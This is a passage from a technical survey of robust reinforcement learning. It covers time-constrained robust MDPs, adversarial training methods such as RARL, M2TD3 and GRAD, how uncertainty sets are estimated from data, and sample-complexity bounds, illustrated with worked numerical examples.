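Many real disturbances lie between the static adversary, which never changes the kernel, and the adaptive one, which may replace it at every step. Wind may strengthen over several minutes, but it rarely reverses from one second to the next. A worn bearing stays worn, and a traffic jam takes time to form and clear.

*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a pendulum whose mass and rod length are uncertain. Each pair of values determines the whole transition kernel, so the transition probabilities in different states are linked. But if the adversary can choose a new pair at every step, the pendulum can be heavy and short at one step and light and long at the next. No real pendulum behaves like this, and a policy that prepares for it may give up reward unnecessarily.

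Designers often accept this conservatism because the alternative is harder to compute. *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) lets the unknown parameters of a simple vehicle change at every step and acknowledges that this is conservative. Treating them as fixed but unknown would make the problem partially observable and much more complex to solve.

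### Limiting the rate of change

Zouitine and colleagues collect the uncertain quantities, such as mass and length, in a parameter vector $\psi$, which must stay in a set $\Psi$. In their time-constrained robust MDP, the vector can move by at most $L$ per step:

$$\|\psi_{t+1}-\psi_t\|\le L.$$

If $L=0$, the adversary is static. If $L$ is at least the distance between the two farthest points of $\Psi$, the limit has no effect. For a given policy and starting value, increasing $L$ never raises the worst-case return.

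The values that the adversary can choose now depend on its previous choice, so the ordinary robust Bellman equation no longer applies. The remedy is to add $\psi$ to the state. At each step the adversary picks a change $b$ of length at most $L$, and the equation becomes

$$v(s,\psi)=\max_{d}\;\min_{\|b\|\le L}\;\sum_a d(a)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p_{\psi+b}(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s',\psi+b)\Big],$$

where $d(a)$ is again the probability of choosing action $a$. In this enlarged model the adversary can choose $b$ separately for each pair $(s,\psi)$, which restores the product structure that dynamic programming needs. Zouitine and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction, so value iteration converges. The cost is a larger model. With three parameters and ten possible values for each, there are 1,000 times as many states.

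For the machine from the earlier sections, limiting how fast the failure probability $q$ can rise gives a higher guarantee. At its fast setting, the machine earns 1 per step, $q$ lies between 0.05 and 0.15, and the robust value without the limit is 4.26. If $q$ is now 0.05 and can rise by at most 0.01 per step, the worst case is a steady rise to 0.15 over ten steps, and the guarantee is 5.40.

This improvement depends on knowing where $q$ starts. If $q$ could start at 0.15, the guarantee would still be 4.26, because a $q$ that stays at its worst value satisfies any limit on change. A limit can help even without a known start if different states have different worst parameters. In the earlier example with the states Left and Right, the adversary reduced the return from 4.99 to 0 by switching between two extreme kernels at every step. A tight limit would prevent this switching.

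### Whether the agent sees the parameter

The best action in the enlarged model may depend on $\psi$. Suppose the machine's operator can also choose the slow setting, which guarantees 4.55 on its own. If the operator can measure $q$, they should run the machine fast while $q$ is at most 0.12 and slowly after that, which guarantees 5.45. Otherwise, they need another way to decide when to switch.

Zouitine and colleagues therefore test three variants, which differ in what the policy receives:

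- **Oracle-TC** sees the current state and the true parameter.
- **Stacked-TC** sees the current state together with the previous state and action, from which it may be able to infer the parameter roughly.
- **Vanilla TC** sees only the current state.

Only Oracle-TC keeps the convergence guarantee. When the parameter is hidden, there may be no optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and the values may not converge. Stacked-TC uses one transition to approximate the missing information, but that may not be enough to identify the parameter.

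For the other two variants, Zouitine and colleagues prove a weaker result about how quickly the robust objective $J$ of a given policy can change. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the entries of each transition row change by a total of at most $L_P$ per step, and that each reward changes by at most $L_r$. Then

$$|J(t_0+t)-J(t_0)|\le t\left(\frac{\gamma L_P}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{L_r}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

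This bound can be very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$, $L_P=0.001$ and unchanging rewards, it grows by 9.9 per step, while no return can exceed 100. After 11 steps the bound is above 100 and no longer rules out any outcome. It also doesn't show how close the policy is to the best one.

### Training against a learned adversary

A walking robot has continuous positions and speeds, so no algorithm can list its states and update the value of each one. Researchers instead train a neural network policy while searching for harmful disturbances.

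*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used version of this idea, known as RARL. A second network, the adversary, observes the state and applies forces to chosen parts of the robot, such as its feet. Its reward is the negative of the agent's. Training alternates between improving the agent against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed agent. An agent trained against only one unchanging adversary could learn little beyond how to counter that adversary.

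Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each of five simulated tasks. RARL policies held up better than ordinary ones against a newly trained adversary and when the robot's mass or the ground's friction differed from training. Raising the limit on the adversary's force makes training more pessimistic. If the limit is too high, learning becomes unstable, and in the extreme the agent can never complete its task.

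*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) presents M2TD3, in which the adversary chooses physical parameters instead of forces. The parameters stay fixed during each run. One network estimates the return for every combination of state, action and parameters. The algorithm uses these estimates to improve the policy while moving the parameters towards values that lower the return.

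Tanabe and colleagues write that the main difficulty is estimating the worst case, which they consider intractable in general. As in the wind example, the search can stop too soon, and the policy may then become robust near the parameter value the search found but perform poorly elsewhere. To reduce this risk, M2TD3 keeps several candidates for the worst parameter, trains against whichever is currently the most harmful, and replaces those that are too close together or rarely the worst.

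Several candidates make a better search but still do not prove that it has found the minimum. For a policy $\pi$, let $\hat\kappa$ be the behaviour of a trained attacker that respects the limits. Its result is one of the values over which the worst case takes the minimum, so

$$\inf_{\kappa}R(\pi,\kappa)\;\le\;R(\pi,\hat\kappa).$$

If the agent's return averages 3,000 against a trained attacker, its true worst case is at most 3,000, allowing for sampling error. It could be 500, because a better attacker may exist. Testing against a trained attacker can therefore disprove a claimed guarantee but can't establish one. A guarantee requires a lower bound on the worst case, which robust value iteration provides.

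### Slow drift in simulated robots

Zouitine and colleagues tested their approach on five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In each task, three parameters could vary, such as friction and the masses of two body parts. They rescaled each parameter's range to run from 0 to 1 and set $L=0.001$, so a parameter can cross its whole range at most once in a 1,000-step run.

They added the limit on drift to both RARL and M2TD3. The baselines included the original methods, an ordinary agent trained with TD3, and domain randomisation, which draws parameters at random during training and aims for a high average. Each agent trained for five million steps, with ten repetitions. A new attacker then trained against each finished agent for another five million steps, under the same limit.

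On a combined score that sets TD3 at 0 and M2TD3 at 1, the time-constrained versions of M2TD3 scored 3.07 when the agent saw the parameter, 2.10 when the agent had to infer it, and 2.90 when the agent saw only the state. The state-only version has no convergence guarantee, but it scored close to the version that saw the parameter, which has one. That guarantee covers exact value iteration, not neural networks. An M2TD3 agent that saw the parameter but trained without the time constraint scored 1.39, so access to the parameter does not explain most of the gain.

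The table gives raw returns because the combined score gives a lot of weight to tasks in which TD3 and M2TD3 perform similarly. The combined score also ranks M2TD3 above TD3 on HumanoidStandup, where TD3 has the higher raw score. TC-M2TD3 is the variant that receives only the state as input. For the last three columns, Zouitine and colleagues tried 1,000 fixed parameter combinations and recorded the worst result.

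| Task | M2TD3, drift | Domain randomisation, drift | TC-M2TD3, drift | M2TD3, worst fixed | Domain randomisation, worst fixed | TC-M2TD3, worst fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,622 | 7,247 | 7,181 | 2,323 | 20 | −271 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,671 | 4,986 | 6,516 | 2,032 | 2,211 | 3,287 |
| Hopper | 1,120 | 1,642 | 2,511 | 274 | 245 | 333 |
| HumanoidStandup | 102,839 | 109,618 | 129,183 | 71,901 | 64,887 | 73,428 |
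| Walker | 4,078 | 4,380 | 4,964 | 2,214 | 1,318 | 2,604 |

Under drift, TC-M2TD3 beat M2TD3 in every task and beat domain randomisation in four. It also did well in the static test, though its leads on Hopper, HumanoidStandup and Walker were small compared with the variation between repetitions. The exception was Ant, where it lost almost everything M2TD3 had gained. Ant is difficult for other methods too. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) reports poor worst-case scores there and conjectures that the cause is the wide range of masses and frictions, since an ant with almost no mass or friction moves chaotically.

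The static results also show that the drift scores are not worst cases over all starting values. Parameters that never change satisfy every limit on drift. If they start at the worst combination for Ant and stay there, TC-M2TD3 earns about −271, so its drift score of 7,181 is not a guarantee for every start. The same kind of gap appears in all five tasks. Taking the minimum of 1,000 noisy averages makes the static score somewhat too low, but that could hardly explain a difference of more than 7,000.

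The drift scores are much closer to the average over the fixed combinations. For TC-M2TD3 on Ant, that average is 7,367, and the score under the drift attack was less than 3% lower. The drop was also below 3% on HumanoidStandup and Walker, about 9% on Hopper and 23% on HalfCheetah. The drops may be this small because most runs started far from the worst combinations and the attacker could not reach them in time. The results support the claim that the agents handle slow drift from typical starting points.

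In further tests the parameters followed random or scripted paths, and some changed much faster than in training. The time-constrained agents usually did best in these tests too, but it is less clear how much of their advantage comes from the time constraint itself. M2TD3 assumes that parameters stay fixed during a run, so it does not train agents for sudden changes. TC-M2TD3 also differs from M2TD3 in using an adversary network instead of a list of candidate parameters.

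Oracle-TC needs the true parameter during both training and deployment. The other variants need it only during training, when a simulator can supply it. Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge that performance may degrade if the real disturbance lies outside the parameters they chose to vary.

### Limits on successive perturbations

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, put a similar limit on an attacker that alters what the agent observes or does. Write $p_t$ for the perturbation at step $t$. The attacker has to satisfy two constraints:

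$$\|p_t\|\le\epsilon,\qquad \|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\epsilon.$$

The first is the usual budget for each step. The second makes the perturbations temporally coupled, so a strong push to the left cannot become a strong push to the right one step later. In most of the experiments, $\bar\epsilon$ was a fifth of $\epsilon$.

The GRAD training method keeps a growing collection of agents and another of attackers. In each round, it plays all the agents against all the attackers and computes an equilibrium, which gives the probability with which each side uses each of its members. It then trains a new agent against attackers drawn with these probabilities, trains a new attacker against agents drawn the same way, and adds both to the collections. The variety of attackers makes it harder for an agent to succeed by adapting to just one.

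Liang and colleagues prove that this process ends at an approximate equilibrium if there are finitely many actions and steps and if each newly trained member is close to the best possible response. The robots in the experiments have continuous actions, and ordinary training does not reveal how close a response is to the best one. The theorem therefore does not establish the measured scores as guarantees.

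In the five tasks, the budgets for attacks on observations were 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant, and 0.1 for Humanoid. The budgets for attacks on actions were 0.2 for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and 0.15 for Ant and Humanoid. After training each agent, Liang and colleagues trained new attackers against it from scratch and reported its average return against the strongest.

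The next table shows results for attacks on actions, which effectively change the robot's dynamics. AR-PPO is an older method for handling altered actions. WocaR-PPO estimates the worst case during training without a separate adversary network.

| Task | AR-PPO, uncoupled | AR-PPO, coupled | WocaR-PPO, uncoupled | WocaR-PPO, coupled | GRAD, uncoupled | GRAD, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
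| Hopper | 1,235 | 974 | 2,943 | 2,673 | 3,039 | 3,125 |
| Walker2d | 1,305 | 1,120 | 3,269 | 2,860 | 3,298 | 3,179 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,523 | 1,439 | 3,840 | 4,018 | 4,016 | 4,320 |
| Ant | 1,120 | 679 | 3,345 | 3,260 | 3,569 | 3,619 |
| Humanoid | 1,117 | 585 | 3,419 | 3,132 | 4,106 | 4,156 |

GRAD has the highest return in every task under both kinds of attack. The comparison with ATLA, which alternates between training one agent and one attacker, reflects the amount of training as well as the method, because ATLA trained for 2 or 10 million steps and GRAD for 10 or 20 million.

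### When a more restricted attacker does more damage

Every coupled sequence of perturbations also satisfies the ordinary budget, so an uncoupled attacker could use it too. The agent's lowest possible return under uncoupled attacks therefore cannot exceed its lowest possible return under coupled ones. If the attackers had found both minima, the uncoupled return would never be higher.

The coupled attacker did more damage in ten of the table's fifteen comparisons: all five tasks for AR-PPO, four for WocaR-PPO and one for GRAD. On Humanoid, AR-PPO earned 1,117 against the uncoupled attacker and 585 against the coupled one, a gap many times larger than the standard errors. The uncoupled attacker could have made the same perturbations but had not found them, so 1,117 was not the worst case.

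The coupled attack also did more damage to WocaR-PPO than the uncoupled one in all five tasks when the attacker could alter either observations or actions at each step. When Liang and colleagues varied $\bar\epsilon$ for an attacker on WocaR-PPO's observations, the attack was most damaging at $\bar\epsilon=0.02$ and became weaker as they relaxed the constraint, even though relaxing it only gives the attacker more options.

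The reported agent had the median result among ten repetitions, so the two columns for a method may describe different agents. This does not affect the argument, because if every agent's true uncoupled minimum is no higher than its coupled minimum, the same holds for the medians.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the second constraint helps the attacker by leaving fewer possibilities to search. A steady push in one direction can topple a robot, whereas pushes that keep changing direction may cancel out. An attacker that starts with random, unrelated perturbations may take a long time to discover the steady push. The coupling constraint rules out most of the perturbations that keep changing direction from the start.

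For uncoupled attacks, the lower of the two scores is the better estimate, since both attackers stay within the ordinary budget. GRAD still leads in every task, scoring 4,016 against 3,840 for WocaR-PPO on HalfCheetah and 4,106 against 3,132 on Humanoid. This is good evidence that GRAD is more robust than WocaR-PPO against attackers of the kinds studied. All these scores are still upper bounds on the true worst case.

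In a later version of the paper, Liang and colleagues also changed the robots' physical properties. Restricting the range of one of HalfCheetah's actuators, a change outside the perturbation budget, reduced GRAD's return by more than three quarters, from 6,047 to 1,369. GRAD still outperformed two agents designed for uncertain dynamics, which earned 1,143 and 768.

### Benchmarks and successors

Later benchmarks aim to make comparisons between methods more consistent. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) provides six MuJoCo tasks with two types of uncertainty set, so that researchers can test different methods under the same conditions. The benchmark by Gu and colleagues also covers disturbed rewards and treats random disturbances as the easy setting and adversarial ones as the hard setting.

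In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) extended temporally coupled attacks to tasks with a safety cost, such as a penalty for entering a dangerous area. The limit on the change between successive perturbations grows during the run, by an amount that depends on the size of the previous perturbation. They trained an attacker to lower the agent's reward and raise its safety cost. Against this attacker, their method had the lowest safety cost of four methods in all four tasks. In Ball-Run, its safety cost was 1.56, compared with 29 to 242 for the other methods.

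Xu and colleagues' results show that this attacker was not the worst case, although they call it that. Their agent earned more reward under the attack than without it in every task, for example 1,155 instead of 1,032 in Ball-Run. The attacker was supposed to minimize the reward minus a fraction of the safety cost. Because the reward rose much more than the cost, it would have done better by leaving the observations unchanged. An older attack that only tries to raise the cost, and has no coupling constraint, also caused a higher cost for their agent than this one did in all four tasks.

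The choice of training settings can make an attacker look weak. GRAD's tests on observations used PA-AD, an attacker from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) whose optimality guarantee requires full knowledge of the agent's policy. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 PA-AD attackers that differed only in their training settings. Settings that produced a strong attacker against one defence often produced a weak one against another. A study that uses the same few settings throughout may therefore overrate a defence because those settings produce a weak attacker against it.

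*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* recommends testing an agent against many attackers and reporting the lowest return, or the average return against the most damaging few per cent of them, because an agent with a good average may still fail badly against some attackers. The lowest of 432 results is a tighter upper bound on the worst-case return than a single result. A lower bound requires a calculation that covers every permitted perturbation, including those that no attacker has tried.

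## How uncertainty sets are estimated from data

The guarantees so far assume that the uncertainty set is given. For a real system, a designer has to build it, usually from a limited record of what happened after each action in each state. The set depends on how the designer measures distance from the estimated row of transition probabilities, and on how large a distance the designer allows.

### A centre and a radius

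Most methods estimate each nominal row by counting. If the record contains $N$ uses of action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s')$ of them led to state $s'$, the estimated probability is $\hat P(s')=N(s')/N$. The uncertainty set then contains every row $P$ within a chosen radius of $\hat P$. Ou and Bi call sets of this kind discrepancy-based. Three common measures of distance are

$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}|P(s')-\hat P(s')|,\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\sum_{s'}P(s')\ln\frac{P(s')}{\hat P(s')},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{s'}\frac{(P(s')-\hat P(s'))^2}{\hat P(s')}.$$

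Total variation (TV) is the amount of probability that has to move from some outcomes to others. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) and chi-square divergences measure each change relative to the outcome's estimated probability, so adding 0.05 to a rare outcome increases them far more than adding it to a common one. The Wasserstein distance also depends on how far the probability moves. If "worn" lies at distance 1 from "working" and "failed" at distance 10, a limit of 0.5 allows half of the probability to move from "working" to "worn", but only a twentieth to move to "failed".

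For the machine from the earlier sections, raising the failure probability from 0.10 to 0.15 is a change of 0.05 in total variation, 0.0122 in KL divergence and 0.0278 in chi-square divergence. With these values as radii, all three sets allow failure probabilities up to 0.15 when the estimate is 0.10, but their upper limits differ greatly when failures are rare.

| Estimated failure probability | Highest value, TV set | Highest value, KL set | Highest value, chi-square set |
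|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

For an estimate of 0.001, the machine's robust value is 6.85 with the TV set and 9.47 with the chi-square set.

### From the radius to a level of confidence

Statistical theory links the radius to the number of observations. If the $N$ observations are independent draws from the true row $P_0$, and $S$ next states are possible, a standard inequality gives

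$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat P,P_0)>\sigma\big]\le(2^S-2)\,e^{-2N\sigma^2}.$$

For the machine, which has two possible next states, 738 observations are enough for a set of radius 0.05 to contain the true row with 95% confidence. A row with 100 possible next states needs about 14,500. The inequality is conservative, and the usual normal approximation gives only 139 observations for the machine. Under either calculation, halving the radius takes four times as much data.

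Write $\hat{\mathcal P}$ for the set built from the data, $\hat\pi$ for the policy that is optimal for it and $\hat v$ for that policy's robust value. The percentile guarantee, which the first section described in words, is

$$\Pr\big[R(\hat\pi,P_0)\ge\hat v\big]\;\ge\;\Pr\big[P_0\in\hat{\mathcal P}\big].$$

The right-hand side is the coverage. Both probabilities are over the data sets that the designer might have collected. With 95% coverage, at least 95 of every 100 such data sets would lead to a policy whose expected return is no lower than the value computed for it.

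The guarantee holds even though the designer chooses the policy after seeing the data. If the set contains the true kernel, the robust values of all policies are valid lower bounds at once, so the bound is still valid for the policy with the highest robust value. Separate 95% bounds for 1,000 policies would not give this guarantee, because about 50 of them could be false, and a false bound is more likely than a true one to be the highest.

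### Twenty rows at once

Coverage has to hold for the whole kernel, and this is where calculations often go wrong. Suppose that a model has 20 state-action pairs and that each row's set contains the true row with probability 0.95. If the errors in different rows are independent, the probability that all 20 sets succeed is

$$0.95^{20}\approx0.36.$$

If the errors are dependent, joint coverage could be anything from 0 to 95%. It would be 0 if, for every possible data set, exactly one row's uncertainty set failed to contain the true values.

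The union bound holds even if the rows' failures are dependent, because the probability that at least one row fails is never more than the sum of their individual failure probabilities. To keep this sum at 5%, each of the 20 rows may fail with probability 0.25%, so each needs 99.75% confidence. Independence would lower this requirement only to 99.74%.

With the extra confidence, keeping the radius at 0.05 for the machine's row takes 1,337 observations instead of 738. If the number of observations is fixed, the radius grows by about 35%. For 1,000 rows it would grow by only about 70%, because it depends on the square root of a logarithm.

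### A bias that every sample shares

These calculations cover only sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose a simulator gives the machine a failure probability of 0.10, but the real probability is 0.20. After 100 simulated steps and an estimate of 0.10, the 95% range extends to 0.236, which includes the real probability. The resulting guarantee of 3.20 is below the machine's real worth of 3.57. After 1,000 steps with the same estimate, the extra data have shrunk the range around the wrong centre. It stops at 0.143, and the resulting guarantee of 4.37 is false.

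Real records can have the same fault if a sensor misses some failures or all the data come from one mild season. The union bound does not account for this because it only adds up the probabilities of sampling errors, and a shared bias can shift all 20 centres together.

The radius therefore has to allow for sampling error and for the difference between the source of the data and the real system. In total variation, the two allowances add up. If the sampling error is at most 0.043 and the simulator's row is within 0.10 of the real one, a radius of 0.143 covers both. The sample size determines the 0.043, but the 0.10 requires other evidence, such as trials on the real machine. Any allowance for changes after deployment also requires other evidence.

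### Transitions that the data do not contain

An event with probability 0.01 has a 37% chance of never occurring in 100 observations. If it never occurs, its estimated probability is 0, and a KL set around the estimate excludes the true row at any finite radius, because the divergence is infinite for any row that gives the event positive probability. A chi-square set excludes the true row for the same reason. Enlarging either set therefore cannot raise coverage for this row above 63%.

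A total variation set with a radius of at least 0.01 does allow the missing event, but it also allows every other missing transition, including impossible ones, such as a robot jumping across a warehouse in one step. A designer can exclude these by listing the possible next states beforehand, or use a Wasserstein set, which allows less probability to shift to states that are farther away.

Another solution is to reverse the KL divergence and measure $\hat P$ relative to $P$. The resulting set is a likelihood region, containing the rows under which the observed data would not be too improbable. If a transition was never observed, its probability $q$ can take any value satisfying $-\ln(1-q)\le\delta$, where $\delta$ is the radius. With $\delta=0.02$, $q$ can be nearly 0.02. Two sets described as "KL balls" can therefore differ in whether they allow transitions missing from the data.

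### How many samples a robust policy needs

Other theoretical work examines how much data an algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal robust policy. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies an algorithm that estimates the nominal kernel from samples, draws a ball around each row with a radius the designer chooses, and runs robust value iteration. Its theorems state how many samples bring the policy's robust value within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible one, with both values defined over the ball around the true nominal kernel. The theorems do not address whether the deployed system lies inside that ball.

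The algorithm requires a generative model, which is a simulator that can try any action from any state. It draws $N$ independent next states from a fixed nominal kernel for each of the $SA$ state-action pairs, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. Hospitals can't sample this way, because they can't put a patient into a chosen state of health 1,000 times. For data that has already been collected, Shi and colleagues replace $SA$ in their sample-size rates with $1/\mu_{\min}$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the share of the data that comes from the least observed pair. If one of 1,000 pairs supplies a millionth of the data, the required sample size is 1,000 times larger than if all pairs were equally common.

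*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding results for KL sets. These results depend on $p_{\min}$, the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel. The table's numbers are for 1,000 state-action pairs, $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=1$ and rewards between 0 and 1. They leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful only for comparison.

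| Problem | Order of the number of samples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ | $10^9$ |
| TV set, radius $\sigma$ | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2}$ | $10^8$ for $\sigma=0.1$ |
| Chi-square set, radius $\sigma$ (upper bound) | $\dfrac{SA(1+\sigma)}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$ | $2\times10^{11}$ for $\sigma=1$ |
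| KL set, radius below both $(1-\gamma)^2$ and $p_{\min}$ | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ | $10^9$ |
| KL set, radius at least $\ln(1/p_{\min})$ | $\dfrac{SA}{p_{\min}}$ | $10^5$ for $p_{\min}=0.01$ |

With TV sets, learning a robust policy never takes more samples than learning an ordinary one, up to these factors, and it can take fewer. The reason is that the adversary can always move a share $\sigma$ of the probability to the worst state. Let $G$ be the gap between the highest and lowest robust values. A good state can be better than the worst one by at most a single reward plus whatever part of the gap survives the adversary's move, so

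$$G\le1+\gamma(1-\sigma)G,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad G\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\sigma)}\le\frac1\sigma.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the values of any two states differ by at most about 9, while in an ordinary problem they could differ by nearly 100. Errors in the estimated probabilities matter less when the values are this close. Less data is needed because the objective is more pessimistic, which does not show how well the policy performs in the real system.

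Chi-square and KL sets can magnify small errors in rare probabilities. In the KL set with radius 0.0122, an estimated failure probability of 0.001 gives a worst case of 0.009, and an estimate of 0.002 gives 0.012. The worst case therefore changes by about three times as much as the estimate, whereas in a total variation (TV) set it would change by the same amount as the estimate.

For chi-square sets with a radius near 1, Shi and colleagues prove that the extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is unavoidable. For KL sets, Wang and colleagues show that the sample requirement must grow in proportion to $1/p_{\min}$ over a range of intermediate radii. Their upper and lower bounds do not match everywhere, but they are much closer to each other than earlier bounds were. The first upper bounds contained the factor $e^{1/(1-\gamma)}$, which is about $10^{43}$ for $\gamma=0.99$.

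The number in the last row of the table is small because each possible transition only has to appear in the data once when the radius is at least $\ln(1/p_{\min})$. Making a next state certain when its nominal probability is $p$ takes a KL divergence of $\ln(1/p)$, so at that radius the adversary can make any possible transition certain, and the nominal probabilities no longer affect the worst case.

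The comparison with ordinary learning also depends on the objective. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, study the long-run average reward with TV sets of radius at most $\sigma$. Let $H_0$ measure how much the starting state matters under the best ordinary policy, and let $H_\sigma$ be the same quantity for the robust problem. The number of samples is of order

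$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}\times\begin{cases}\min\{H_0,H_\sigma\} & \text{if }\varepsilon\text{ is above about }\sigma H_0,\\[2pt] \min\{H_0,H_\sigma\}+\sigma H_\sigma^2 & \text{if }\varepsilon\text{ is below it.}\end{cases}$$

The dividing line exists because the best robust average is at most $\sigma H_0$ below the best ordinary one, so solving the ordinary problem is good enough if the designer can tolerate an error of that size. With $\sigma=0.01$, $H_0=10$ and $H_\sigma=50$, the line is at an error of 0.1. Below it, the factor after $SA/\varepsilon^2$ rises from 10 to 35, so robustness requires more samples here even with TV sets. Yang and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds, assuming that under every policy and permitted kernel the process settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting.

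### Learning only by acting

Without a generative model, a program can learn about a state only by reaching it. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make robust learning impossible. In its example, a good state gives a reward of 1 per step and a bad state gives 0. In the training environment, the process starts in the good state and never leaves it. The total-variation (TV) uncertainty set also allows the process to move to the bad state with probability $\rho$, where one of the two actions is more likely to lead back to the good state. The program never visits the bad state during training, so it cannot learn which action that is.

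Suppose $\rho=0.1$, an episode lasts three steps, and the nominal chance of recovery is 0.9 with the better action and 0.5 with the other. Choosing the wrong action then lowers the robust value by $0.1\times0.4=0.04$. However long it trains, every learner loses at least 0.02 per episode on average in at least one of the two versions of the problem. A generative model removes this difficulty because it lets the learner query the bad state directly.

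A tiny chance of reaching the bad state during training hardly helps, because at a probability of $2^{-30}$ per episode, the program would reach it on average only once in about a billion episodes.

Lu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the lowest robust value of any state is zero. This holds, for example, if the process can end in a permanent failure that pays nothing. The adversary then does the most damage by moving probability to a state in which no decision matters, so the program loses nothing by never having practised there. Under this condition the TV set is equivalent to one that contains only transitions possible in training, with future values multiplied by $1-\rho$. Their algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried, which makes it explore. For episodes of $H$ steps, it needs about

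$$\min\{H,1/\rho\}\,\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. With $\rho=0$, this matches the best rate for ordinary online learning. The condition suits a machine that can fail for good. It does not suit a robot that can fall and has to learn how to get up.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, replace this condition with a limit on how much more often the worst-case environment visits a state than the training environment does. Let $d_h^\pi(s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ in training, and $q_h^\pi(s)$ the same probability under the worst kernel for that policy. Their measure is the largest ratio:

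$$C=\sup_{\pi,h,s}\frac{q_h^\pi(s)}{d_h^\pi(s)}.$$

If a state is reached in one episode out of 1,000 during training and one out of 10 in the worst case, then $C$ is at least 100. He et al. give an algorithm for TV, KL and chi-square sets whose total shortfall over $K$ episodes grows in proportion to $\sqrt{CK}$, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence in general. For KL sets, they also assume that no positive transition probability is too small. Their hardest examples have $C=2^{2A}$, where $A$ is the number of actions. With 10 actions, $C$ is about a million, so the shortfall is about 1,000 times larger than for $C=1$.

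The ratio is difficult to check in advance, because it depends on the worst-case kernels that the program is trying to guard against. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, therefore drop the condition for chi-square and KL sets. They argue that rarely visited states do not cause the same trouble there as with TV sets. Their bounds are of order

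$$\frac{H^5(1+\sigma)SA}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for chi-square sets},\qquad \frac{H^5e^{2H^2}SA}{p_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for KL sets},$$

where $p_{\min}$ now refers to the transitions that the best robust policy uses. The KL bound is too large to be practical. For episodes of only 10 steps, $e^{2H^2}$ is about $10^{87}$.

The chi-square bound is hard to reconcile with a simple example. In a corridor of 60 steps, each step in training moves the process onward with probability ½ and otherwise to a safe state that gives a reward of 1 per step from then on. At the end of the corridor, one action leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. A chi-square set of radius 1 allows the process to move onward with certainty at every step, so the robust value depends on the final choice. The worst-case chance of the reward is 0.6 with the better action and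 0 with the other. In training, the process reaches the end about once in $10^{18}$ episodes. The bound of Ghosh and colleagues grows only as a power of the corridor's length, while the time before the first useful observation doubles with every added step. The hard examples of He and colleagues also include chi-square sets, so it is safer to treat some condition on visits as necessary.

*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) extends online learning to several agents and to problems with too many states to list in a table. Its guarantee for total variation (TV) sets still assumes both permanent failure states and a bounded ratio of worst-case visits to training visits.

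### Joint regions and Bayesian sets

If the sampling errors in different rows are independent, a joint region for all rows can give a better guarantee than a separate ball for each row, as the earlier comparison of balls and cubes showed. Wiesemann and colleagues build their joint region around the maximum-likelihood estimate, the kernel that makes the observed data most probable. Wang and Si describe the large-sample version of this region, an ellipsoid that is not rectangular.

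To see what the designer gains, suppose the robot has tried each of the ten river crossings 100 times and failed 10 times at each. Every estimated risk is then 0.10, with a standard error of 0.03. The table uses the normal approximation and 95% confidence.

| Method | Risk at each river in the worst case | Guaranteed chance of ten safe crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges with a union bound | 0.184 | 0.13 |
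| Joint ellipsoid | 0.141 | 0.22 |
| One bound for this route only | 0.116 | 0.29 |

The estimated chance of success is 0.35. The first two methods let the designer compare policies and choose the best. The third method works directly with the average risk along the route and is valid only if the designer chose the route before seeing the data.

Known links between rows can also reduce the uncertainty. In one example by Suilen and colleagues, a transition probability under one action is exactly twice the corresponding probability under another, so observations of either action help estimate the same unknown number.

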